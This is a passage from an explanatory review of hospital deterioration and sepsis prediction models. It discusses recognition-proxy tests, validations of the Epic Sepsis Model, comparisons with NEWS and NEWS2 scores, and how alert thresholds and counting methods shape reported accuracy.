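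This model loses some detail because it can't distinguish 13 breaths a minute from 19. Caruana and colleagues lost similar detail when they replaced continuous inputs with bands chosen by medical experts, and their additive model's AUROC fell by about 0.01. The XGBoost documentation says that constraints can improve predictions when there is a strong prior belief about the true relationship. Nobody seems to have published how much two-sided constraints reduce a deterioration model's accuracy.

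Constraints also can't create a response that the records don't support, because a flat curve satisfies the constraint. In the earlier example of promptly treated low blood pressure, a constrained model would predict about the same risk for patients with low and normal pressure. That is better than treating low pressure as protective, but the predicted risk would still be far below the 40% death rate without treatment.

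### Building in a clinical score

A developer can instead start from a clinical score and use data to extend it. *Predicting in-hospital mortality and unanticipated admissions to the intensive care unit* (2018) combined the NEWS total with a separate score for blood tests, giving older results less weight. The AUROC for death or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours rose from 0.877 to 0.901 in Portsmouth and from 0.898 to 0.916 in Oxford. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* (2023) recalibrated NEWS with age and sex on 95,553 Dutch emergency patients, and the new score predicted death in hospital significantly better than NEWS. Both designs kept the original score as a recognisable part.

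A clinical score can also be one of a model's inputs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at a hospital in Wigan, England, whose candidate inputs included NEWS2 and its 12-hour trend. The team first tried logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees, all of which did worse than NEWS2. They then fitted a survival model, which estimates how risk changes over time. Its positive predictive value was 60% at its highest alert level, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 total of 7 or more. The team had set that level to maximise positive predictive value, and the candidate inputs also included blood tests and frailty, so the difference doesn't show how much NEWS2 contributed to the model.

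Using the NEWS2 score as an input has two drawbacks. If a hospital later checks whether the model agrees with NEWS2, it will partly be comparing the score with itself. The model can also more easily learn how staff respond to the score.

The score can also be a training target. The developer adds a penalty for disagreeing with it, so that training minimises

average logarithmic loss + *λ* × average disagreement with NEWS2,

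after attaching a risk to each NEWS2 total. With *λ* at 0, this is ordinary training, and with a very large *λ* the model copies NEWS2, including its sudden steps. Comparing the AUROC at different values of *λ* on new patients would show what the penalty costs. A more selective version applies it only to constructed patients with rare readings, such as a respiratory rate of 7. The model then follows the score where the records contain few patients, and remains free to depart from it where they contain many.

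## Tests that remove what clinicians already suspected

Signs of clinicians' judgment in a hospital record are hard to list, but nearly all appear after someone has begun to suspect a problem. Researchers can therefore remove most of them at once by ignoring every prediction a model made after that moment.

Clinicians don't record the moment they first suspect a problem, so researchers substitute a recorded event, such as a blood culture order, called a recognition proxy. They run real records through the model, or retrieve the scores it produced at the time, and find the earliest proxy for each patient who went on to have the outcome. Then they discard the predictions made after the proxy and recalculate the AUROC. A model that responds to physiology should still rank patients better than chance if their bodies were already changing, but one that depends on clinicians' orders should do much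 worse.

The best-documented tests concern sepsis, because staff who suspect it place a recognisable set of orders.

### Predictions from care alone

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, did the reverse: they kept the records of what clinicians did and left out the physiological measurements. They used the charges that 973 US hospitals recorded on the first calendar day of 42.9 million stays, plus each patient's demographics and admission details. The charges might show that a patient had two troponin tests (for heart damage), a chest X-ray and an aspirin, but they don't include test results, vital signs or notes.

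The team trained neural networks on these data and compared them with published models that used the full record.

| Outcome | AUROC, charges and admission data | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the difference modest. For deaths it is larger than it looks, because an AUROC of 0.89 means ranking 11% of pairs of a patient who died and one who survived wrongly, while 0.95 means ranking 5% wrongly. But the comparison also put the charges model at a disadvantage. The full-record models came from two hospitals, were tuned for each, and had 24 hours of data per patient. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the charges model had only half an hour of data.

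The result shows that care activity is enough for fairly good predictions, but not that full-record models depend on it, since a low oxygen reading and a charge for oxygen treatment carry much of the same information. Demographics and admission details also supplied most of the predictive signal without any charge data.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose these AUROCs as a minimum that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide clinicians. In their example of what could go wrong otherwise, a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that learned from the order might still report a high risk. A model that beats the minimum could still make this error, because it can use physiology and orders together.

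### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

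In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the team, attributes the discrepancy to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained that way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis.

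The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. The model's score reached that threshold in 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late. This ratio is a better guide to the model's usefulness than its AUROC.

Kamran and colleagues then applied the recognition test to the same model at the same hospital. Their data covered 77,582 stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis, and included the scores the model had produced every 20 minutes. They used orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as proxies for clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The first order was most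 often for a lactate test.

For each stay, the team took the highest score before a cut-off and then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row matters little in practice because it credits the model for high scores in patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so the alerts were barely better than picking patients at random.

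Kamran and colleagues also used each type of order as the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures, 0.61 before fluids, 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (a culture or lactate test) and 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). These differences partly reflect how much of the record each cut-off removes, so they don't by themselves show that the model relied on cultures and ignored fluids. Staff ordered cultures for 72% of the patients with sepsis, a median of 46 minutes before the patients met the criteria. They ordered fluids for fewer than 30%, a median of four minutes after the criteria were met, so the fluids cut-off discarded very little.

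### How much of the fall is timing

Moving the cut-off earlier removes the orders, but it also makes the task harder because the patient is less ill, the outcome is further away and the record contains less. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues therefore built a control. Their baseline model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but no orders.

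| Model | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before any order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline did not use information from orders, so losing that information cannot explain its fall. If the fall measures the effect of earlier timing, timing explains about 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, and reliance on orders explains roughly the other 0.06. This division is approximate because the models differed in other ways and nursing scores can reflect a nurse's concern.

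Press coverage put more of the blame on clinicians' orders. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* says the findings suggest the model was "cueing in on" tests and treatments, but does not mention the baseline model. The study firmly supports the conclusion that Epic's first model did not help at Michigan before staff had acted. The reason is less certain, because a model built around physiology did little better than guessing at the same stage.

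The use of each patient's highest score also complicates the result. A longer stay gives a patient more chances to reach a high score. Suppose a model produced independent random numbers. If a patient with sepsis had *m* scores before the cut-off and a patient without sepsis had *n*, the chance that the first patient's highest score was the higher of the two would be

*m* / (*m* + *n*).

At Michigan, patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, which allows about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, or about 258 scores, and these presumably counted until discharge. If so, the random model's AUROC would be 15 / 273, or about 0.05, even though its scores carry no information. Real scores change slowly between predictions, so the effect must be far smaller in practice. It could still help explain an AUROC below 0.5, and it would have lowered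 the baseline's result too.

Directly comparing the times of alerts and orders avoids this problem. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) did so for 60,507 admissions in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*. The model took longer to turn positive than two rule-based scores, SIRS and SOFA. According to EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the model's score reached its higher, more accurate thresholds. At those thresholds, the model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients early enough before the clinicians acted to be useful.

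### The updated model

These results are now mostly of historical interest because Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted trees and which hospitals can refit to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, though more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. They used the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as a proxy for clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. To compare alerts, they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

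| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version of the model is better. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the cut-off moved to the first order. On the same patients, the original model's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 before sepsis onset but lower before the first order.

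However, the improvement is smaller than a comparison with Kamran and colleagues' 0.62 suggests. The original model reached 0.84 at one of the 2026 sites. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, whereas the 2026 data included emergency visits by people who soon went home, and it's easier to rank a patient with sepsis above someone with a minor complaint. Shorter visits also gave patients without sepsis fewer chances to reach a high score. Their median visit lasted about 5 hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, compared with 17 hours at Michigan and 24 at Oregon.

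Wong, Currey and colleagues offer a related explanation for the differences between sites. More of the sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, and sepsis that begins later, in patients already ill with something else, is harder to predict. Similarly, the original model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

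The small fall in AUROC is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the model works independently of clinicians. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a culture and antibiotics, so the recorded onset is often close to the time of those orders. At Michigan, Emory and MetroHealth, the median warning was at most an hour shorter when measured to the first order than when measured to the onset, so moving the cut-off removed little there. Oregon provides a better test because the median warning there shrank from 10.3 hours to 3.4, and the AUROC still fell by only 0.03.

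Staff could also see the second version's alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture, the order would come after the alert and help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the model would look earlier and more accurate than it was. This effect is unlikely to be large, because Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model.

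Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. They tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. Its AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for SEP-1 (the definition behind a US government quality measure) and 0.85 for a third definition designed for public health surveillance.

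Discarding predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. This was almost guaranteed, because the study dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to a culture or antibiotics. SEP-1 gives a fairer test because it dates onset from abnormal physiology and organ dysfunction, and the AUROC for SEP-1 fell slightly.

With lactate orders as the cut-off, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, although Dutta and colleagues say in their discussion that there was no significant degradation. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure summarises positive predictive value across thresholds and tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. Both changes probably occurred because the analysis kept a sicker group, perhaps mainly patients who had a lactate test. Sicker patients resemble each other more, so they are harder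 to rank. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the model's AUROC was 0.75 even with no orders removed. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the model was relying on lactate orders, but it does mean that the reassuring overall AUROC depends on including many patients whom nobody would have worried about.

### The number of alerts

A model that passes the recognition test can still flag too many patients to be practical. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues' model flagged 21.2% of all visits, and 11.4% of those flags were correct. It caught 82.4% of sepsis cases but also flagged 19.3% of visits without sepsis, which comes to about 37,200 false flags over the study's 168 days, or roughly 220 a day across the nine hospitals. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best threshold was twice as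 high, but the model still flagged more than a third of them.

The count rises further if every high score is treated as an alert. In the data of Wong, Currey and colleagues, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The study also excluded up to 30% of the sepsis cases at a site because the patients met the criteria within an hour without a blood count, which the model needs for a reliable early score.

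Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much the method of counting matters. They tested the standard version of the updated model, without local tuning, on 31,951 visits and stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Staff did not see the scores.

The team first measured performance per patient. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. They then measured performance per prediction. At each hour of the stay, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62 across the hours, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

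Both AUROCs describe the same model and the same patients. Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient overstates the model's performance. This method discards early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis, and patients without sepsis often go home too soon to produce many false alarms. It also requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which a nurse looking at an alert does not know.

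Other teams reported better prediction-level results. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four. Local tuning may explain some of the difference. How the results were averaged may also matter, because 72% of the sepsis cases in Tuttle and colleagues' data began within 12 hours of arrival. When a study pools predictions from all hours, a model gains by giving everyone higher scores early in the stay. An hour-by-hour comparison removes that advantage.

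Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis silenced later, useful alerts. A hospital should therefore test a model with the silencing rule it plans to use.

### Choosing a recognition proxy

The verdict on a model depends on which event counts as recognition. Yang and colleagues group the options into four kinds.

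| Proxy | Example | Likely timing | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | A note that mentions a possible leak after surgery | Potentially earliest | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | Blood culture, unplanned lactate test, scan | Often before treatment | Some orders are routine |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, fluids, transfer to intensive care | Usually later | Staff have already made a decision |
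| Formal record | Discharge diagnosis, complication grade | Sometimes days later | Staff may assign it after the outcome |

Testers should choose the proxy for clinicians' suspicion before the analysis, then repeat the test with plausible alternatives. They should also state in advance how they will treat routine orders and patients who have no proxy.

For general deterioration, suitable proxies for clinicians' suspicion might include an unplanned blood test, a request for an intensive care review or a call to the rapid response team. On wards that use NEWS2, however, a protocol might require a lactate test whenever the total score reached 5, whether or not anyone suspected deterioration. Counting every such test as recognition would make staff appear to have recognised deterioration earlier than they did, and the model would look slower by comparison.

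### A reference that doesn't use the outcome

Yang and colleagues argue that showing that a model recognises deterioration that has already begun requires stronger evidence than showing that it can rank patients, before the proxy, by their risk of a later event. The tester needs to know when the deterioration first became recognisable, which cannot be determined from the later event.

They prove this with a small example. Suppose a model correctly gives one group of patients a 30% risk of a later event and another group a 70% risk. If the event follows every deterioration and never happens otherwise, then 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are deteriorating now. But if the event follows 80% of deteriorations and also happens to 20% of other patients, the same risks mean that 17% and 83% are deteriorating now. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using data on the event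 alone, however much they collect.

Yang and colleagues therefore propose an independent reference. Reviewers judge each patient at set times, against criteria fixed in advance, and see only what was in the record at each time. A blood sample taken at 09:00 with a result at 11:30 can't influence a judgment about 10:00. The reviewers don't see the model's score, and their cases include patients who stayed well. A validated rule can replace the reviewers. NEWS2 is a possible starting point, but someone would first have to show that it identifies the change in question, and it would be a poor choice for a model that takes NEWS2 as an input.

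Three tests follow:

1. Check that the reference is sound, including how often reviewers agree with each other.
2. Measure the model against the reference, including its calibration and its false alerts per patient-day.
3. Compare the time of the model's first alert with the reference and with the recognition proxy.

Consider an invented patient on the third day after bowel surgery, whom the reviewers assess every two hours.

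| Time | Event | Reviewers' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Pulse 82, respiratory rate 16 | Recovering as expected |
| 08:00 | Pulse 94, respiratory rate 19 | Recovering as expected |
| 10:00 | Pulse 108, respiratory rate 23 | Deteriorating |
| 10:30 | Nurse notes that the patient looks unwell | |
| 11:00 | Model's first alert | |
| 13:00 | Doctor orders blood cultures | |
| 19:00 | Transfer to intensive care | |

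A conventional evaluation would report that the model gave eight hours' warning of the transfer. The alert came two hours before the culture order, which is the proxy for clinicians' suspicion, and the transfer followed six hours after the order. Only the first two hours could have helped anyone recognise the problem. If the patient had waited another three hours for an intensive care bed, the reported warning would have grown to 11 hours with no change in the model.

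The deterioration became recognisable between 08:00 and 10:00, so the staff took three to five hours to order the culture. The alert at 11:00 came after the change was recognisable and before the order, as a developer would hope. An alert at 07:00 would have been a forecast, because the reviewers still saw nothing wrong an hour later. An alert at 09:00 could have been either a forecast or a response to a change that was already recognisable. An alert at 14:00 would have come an hour after the doctor acted, but still five hours before the transfer.

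If the nurse's note is the proxy instead, the model's actual alert came half an hour after it. Neither choice of proxy is wrong. The alert still came before the doctor's order, so it might have helped on a ward where the note went unread.

A model's performance can't be judged from one patient, so the second test has to cover all the assessed patients, including those who recover on their own. Yang and colleagues count a deterioration that resolves without treatment as real, and an alert for it as correct. Their paper is a proposal and analyses no patient data. Reviewing thousands of records hour by hour would be expensive, so they suggest manually reviewing only a sample chosen in advance.

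### Suspicion without an order

Even the earliest proxy for suspicion can come after a clinician first suspects a problem. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may take the vital signs an hour early, and those readings enter the record before any note or order. A model that has learned to use frequent measurement as a warning sign could therefore keep its AUROC in a recognition test while still relying on the nurse's suspicion. The independent reference has the same weakness, because the reviewers also see readings that someone took out of concern.

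Cutting the record short can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis. The model ranks the 60 obvious cases above patients without sepsis 95% of the time, and the 40 subtle cases above them 60% of the time. The overall AUROC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. If staff order tests for the 60 obvious cases on arrival, before the model has produced a score, only the subtle cases remain and the AUROC falls to 0.60. This drop occurs even though the model never used the orders, because the staff recognized the obvious cases early.

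The test measures how well a model ranks the patients whom staff have not yet acted on, and a hospital that wants an early warning should ask for that result. Whether the AUROC falls or holds steady, the test doesn't prove whether the model relies on clinicians' orders or judgment.

A tester can check whether the model uses a particular clinical order by changing only that order and holding the time fixed, as in the tests on constructed patients. For a lactate test, the tester takes the record as it stood just after the order and before the result, then compares the model's predicted risk with and without the order.

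## Comparisons of learned models and clinical scores on patient outcomes

To compare a learned model with a clinical score, researchers usually run both on the same records and check which gave higher risks to the patients who later died or went to intensive care. The result depends partly on where the developers trained the model, which inputs it had and what staff did for the patients at risk.

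### Six scores at seven hospitals

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system in Connecticut. Three were proprietary learned models: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic supplies with its health-record software. The other three were points scores: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The outcome was death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

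The six scores use different scales, so the team matched their alert thresholds to those of NEWS. For moderate risk, they chose the threshold on each score with the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5. For high risk, they chose the threshold with the specificity closest to that of a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUROC | Lowest and highest hospital | Positive predictive value, moderate risk | Positive predictive value, high risk |
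|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 0.866–0.931 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 0.780–0.874 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 0.784–0.870 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 0.746–0.881 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 0.727–0.856 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 0.720–0.806 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

eCARTv5 came first at all seven hospitals, and NEWS beat the Epic index at all seven. At the moderate threshold, staff would have had to answer about 6 eCARTv5 alerts to find one patient who deteriorated within a day, compared with 11 for NEWS and 16 for the Epic index. (The figure for MEWS at that threshold is flattering, because no MEWS threshold matched the sensitivity of the others closely.)

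The next table counts whole stays. A deterioration counts as caught if the score reached the threshold at any time beforehand.

| Score | Stays with an alert, moderate | Caught | Median warning (hours) | Stays with an alert, high | Caught | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 22 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 |
| NEWS | 31.8% | 84.2% | 31 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 |
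| NEWS2 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 28 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 |
| MEWS | 36.3% | 82.6% | 26 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 |
| Rothman Index | 21.0% | 70.7% | 20 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 33.5% | 82.0% | 31 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 |

At the moderate threshold, eCARTv5 detected almost as many deteriorations as NEWS while alerting on 41,540 fewer stays. At the high threshold, it detected 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and also alerted on fewer stays.

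The warning times are harder to interpret. The team counted a missed deterioration as zero hours of warning, so the Rothman Index's median of 0 at the high threshold means only that it missed more than half of the deteriorations. The Epic index missed 46%, which pulls its median down to an hour even if it flagged many of the other patients much earlier. At the moderate threshold, the first NEWS alert came at least 110 hours before the event in a quarter of deteriorations, and an alert that early may have been unrelated to the event.

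eCARTv5's lead is convincing partly because its developers had trained it in Illinois, so it had no home advantage in Connecticut. Edelson and colleagues attribute the lead to its boosted trees and its many extra inputs, especially trends. However, Edelson has equity in AgileMD, the company that obtained eCARTv5's clearance, and both Edelson and Churpek have a patent on eCART that pays royalties. An independent team should repeat the comparison.

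Edelson and colleagues note that the Epic index appeared to outperform NEWS in two of three earlier academic studies, which defined deterioration differently. One of those two studies counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration. If staff called the team because they had seen a high Epic score, the score helped to cause the outcome it was predicting.

A similar effect is possible at Yale, where staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores but not the other four, which the researchers calculated afterwards. Rapid response nurses at four of the seven hospitals also received mobile alerts. But the AUROC of NEWS was 0.012 to 0.031 higher than the Epic index's at those four hospitals and 0.012 to 0.057 higher at the other three, so the alerts probably don't explain why NEWS ranked higher. These comparisons don't show whether the Epic index saves lives, which depends on how staff respond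 to it.

### Models tested where they were trained

Many comparisons test models only on patients from the hospitals where the models were trained. *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* (2023) describes models trained on 11,830 patients at a hospital in Abu Dhabi and tested on another 1,674 there. All the models used only the seven measurements in NEWS to predict death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours.

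| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.778 |
| Neural network | 0.756 |
| NEWS | 0.682 |
| Logistic regression | 0.654 |

Because the inputs were the same, the boosted trees' advantage of 0.096 comes from fitting the weights and curves to local patients. Fitting alone was not enough, since logistic regression was also fitted but did worse than NEWS. Its weights for temperature and systolic pressure were close to zero, although the boosted trees ranked temperature first and systolic pressure third. We would expect this if high and low values are both dangerous, because a straight line has to average their effects.

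NEWS did much worse in Abu Dhabi than at Yale, perhaps partly because of how the researchers reconstructed it from stored records. They assumed that patients were breathing air if no oxygen concentration was recorded, and that they were alert if no level of consciousness was recorded. Only 2.2% of the readings in the test set were counted as taken on oxygen. A nurse at the bedside would have known that a patient was on oxygen and added 2 points to the score. The Abu Dhabi oxygen records were probably incomplete, since the boosted trees didn't use the oxygen input, whereas supplemental oxygen is the most heavily weighted input in eCARTv5.

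The outcome also differed. Of the test readings that preceded an event, about 99% preceded an admission to intensive care, and 21.5% of stays included an event, compared with 4.6% at Yale. A model trained at the hospital could learn when its staff tend to admit patients to intensive care, which NEWS cannot do.

Repeated readings from the same patient also affect the result. The Abu Dhabi test set had 95,755 sets of observations from 2,548 stays, or about 38 per stay. A patient with a chronic lung condition who stays for a month and always breathes fast can add a hundred false alarms to the count for NEWS. Edelson and colleagues avoided this by picking one observation at random from each stay and repeating the analysis 100 times. They note that the three earlier studies of the Epic index, which used every observation, had lower AUROCs for all the scores. Repeated readings can also make a result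 look too precise, because 38 readings from one patient are much weaker evidence than one reading from each of 38 patients.

### Extra inputs in Salford

A learned model with more inputs than NEWS2 may outperform it because of the extra inputs rather than the learning method. A study of 118,886 emergency admissions to Salford Royal Hospital, near Manchester, helps to separate these explanations because its researchers added inputs in stages. They predicted death or critical care within 24 hours of admission. The supplement to *Predicting Acute Clinical Deterioration with Interpretable Machine Learning to support Emergency Care* gives the results for boosted trees, including average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve.

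| Inputs | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | 0.798 | 0.15 |
| Vital signs only | 0.835 | 0.18 |
| Plus other observations | 0.868 | 0.31 |
| Plus blood tests | 0.888 | 0.31 |
| Plus clinical notes | 0.891 | 0.32 |
| Plus triage and use of services | 0.922 | 0.51 |

Refitting the vital signs accounts for less than a third of the improvement in AUROC over NEWS2. Adding the last group of inputs produced the largest gain in average precision, from 0.32 to 0.51. These inputs included whether staff had sent the patient to same-day emergency care, a service for people who can probably go home that day. Patients sent there are at low risk largely because competent staff have already judged them to be. The model was right more often partly because its inputs included that judgement, which NEWS2 does not use.

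When a vital sign in the Salford data was missing or implausible, the researchers filled it in from the NEWS2 points that staff had recorded for it, using the midpoint of the matching band. A respiratory rate with 2 points, for example, became 22.5 breaths a minute. For those readings, the learned model had no more detail than NEWS2, which may have reduced its advantage. Filling in values this way would also make the two agree more than they would on independent measurements. Some points are also ambiguous, since 3 points for respiratory rate could mean 8 breaths a minute or 30. The supplement describes a solution only for oxygen saturation, where the researchers treated ambiguous values as missing.

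*Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024), a second Salford study, reported a far larger gap. It used 174,393 admissions and added the free-text notes that staff write at triage. Its best language-based model had an average precision of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for NEWS.

That gap probably overstates the model's advantage. The AUROC for NEWS was only 0.662, although NEWS2 had reached 0.798 at the same hospital for the same kind of outcome. The best model's inputs included a main diagnosis, and the team converted diagnosis codes into words for the language models. They say they used only admission data, but if these were discharge codes, the result reflects leakage. A version with only triage notes, the presenting complaint and demographics still reached 0.55. That result is more believable, though triage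 notes also record what a clinician thought.

### Fewer alerts or better ones

The choice of threshold can exaggerate a model's advantage, as in the comparison of the Wigan survival model with NEWS2. Joshi and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 60% for the model and 16% for NEWS2. The model's figure was for red alerts, its highest level, which had a sensitivity of 14% in the live test. A NEWS2 of 7 or more had a sensitivity of 38%, although the abstract describes the two sensitivities as comparable. Raising the threshold of almost any useful score makes its alerts rarer and more often correct, so a fair comparison has to hold sensitivity roughly constant.

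A table in the study's appendix covers 11,048 patients admitted between November 2024 and September 2025. It pairs each NEWS2 threshold with the model threshold closest to it in sensitivity.

| NEWS2 threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Model threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | 11% | 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 8 | 24% | 13% | 30 | 27% | 20% |
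| 9 | 18% | 18% | 50 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 70 | 13% | 35% |
| 11 | 10% | 22% | 80 | 12% | 39% |

The model does better than NEWS2 in every row, and its advantage is largest at strict thresholds. But it is always less than twice as good, although it appears almost four times as good in the headline figures. At the usual NEWS2 threshold of 7, the difference is small, and there was no difference in the data used to choose the model's thresholds.

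The table also shows that the positive predictive value of red alerts fell from 60% in the first three months to 39% over the whole period. Deterioration was somewhat rarer in the longer period, and the positive predictive value of NEWS2 also fell, from 16% to 11%. The 60% estimate was uncertain because the first test included only 86 deteriorations.

The timing of the alerts favours the model more clearly. In the first test, among alerts that were eventually followed by a deterioration, 82% of the model's red alerts came within 24 hours of it, compared with 43% of NEWS2 alerts. Joshi and colleagues explain that NEWS2 keeps alerting on patients whose readings are abnormal but stable, while their model also uses changes in those readings. Some of the difference must come from the stricter threshold for red alerts, since fewer patients reach it long before they deteriorate.

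Joshi and colleagues suggest that limits on treatment may partly explain why the Wigan model gives lower risks to older and frailer patients. The same may be true of the Australian model of transfers to intensive care. When transfer is the outcome, a model is scored as correct if it gives a low risk to a patient who is not transferred because of such a limit.

### Models against clinicians

Learned models can also be compared with clinicians and with other models. López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, compared a neural network with four clinicians and two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The network used heart tracings and 801 other inputs from the MIMIC-IV database. All seven predicted death in hospital, mechanical ventilation, the use of drugs to support blood pressure, and kidney dysfunction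 for each of 20 intensive care patients.

In 16 comparisons (four clinicians on four predictions), the clinicians did better than the network in 2, about as well in 5 and worse in 9. The language models, which did not receive the heart tracings, did better in 1 of their 8 comparisons and worse in 5. After seeing the network's predictions, the clinicians did better than the network in 6 of the 16 and worse in 5.

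This is very little evidence. About 15% of the samples in the full dataset came from patients who died in hospital, so 20 chosen at random would include about three, and a clinician's sensitivity for death would depend on those. The clinicians worked from a PDF, without seeing the patient. They made their second set of predictions on the same cases, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again.

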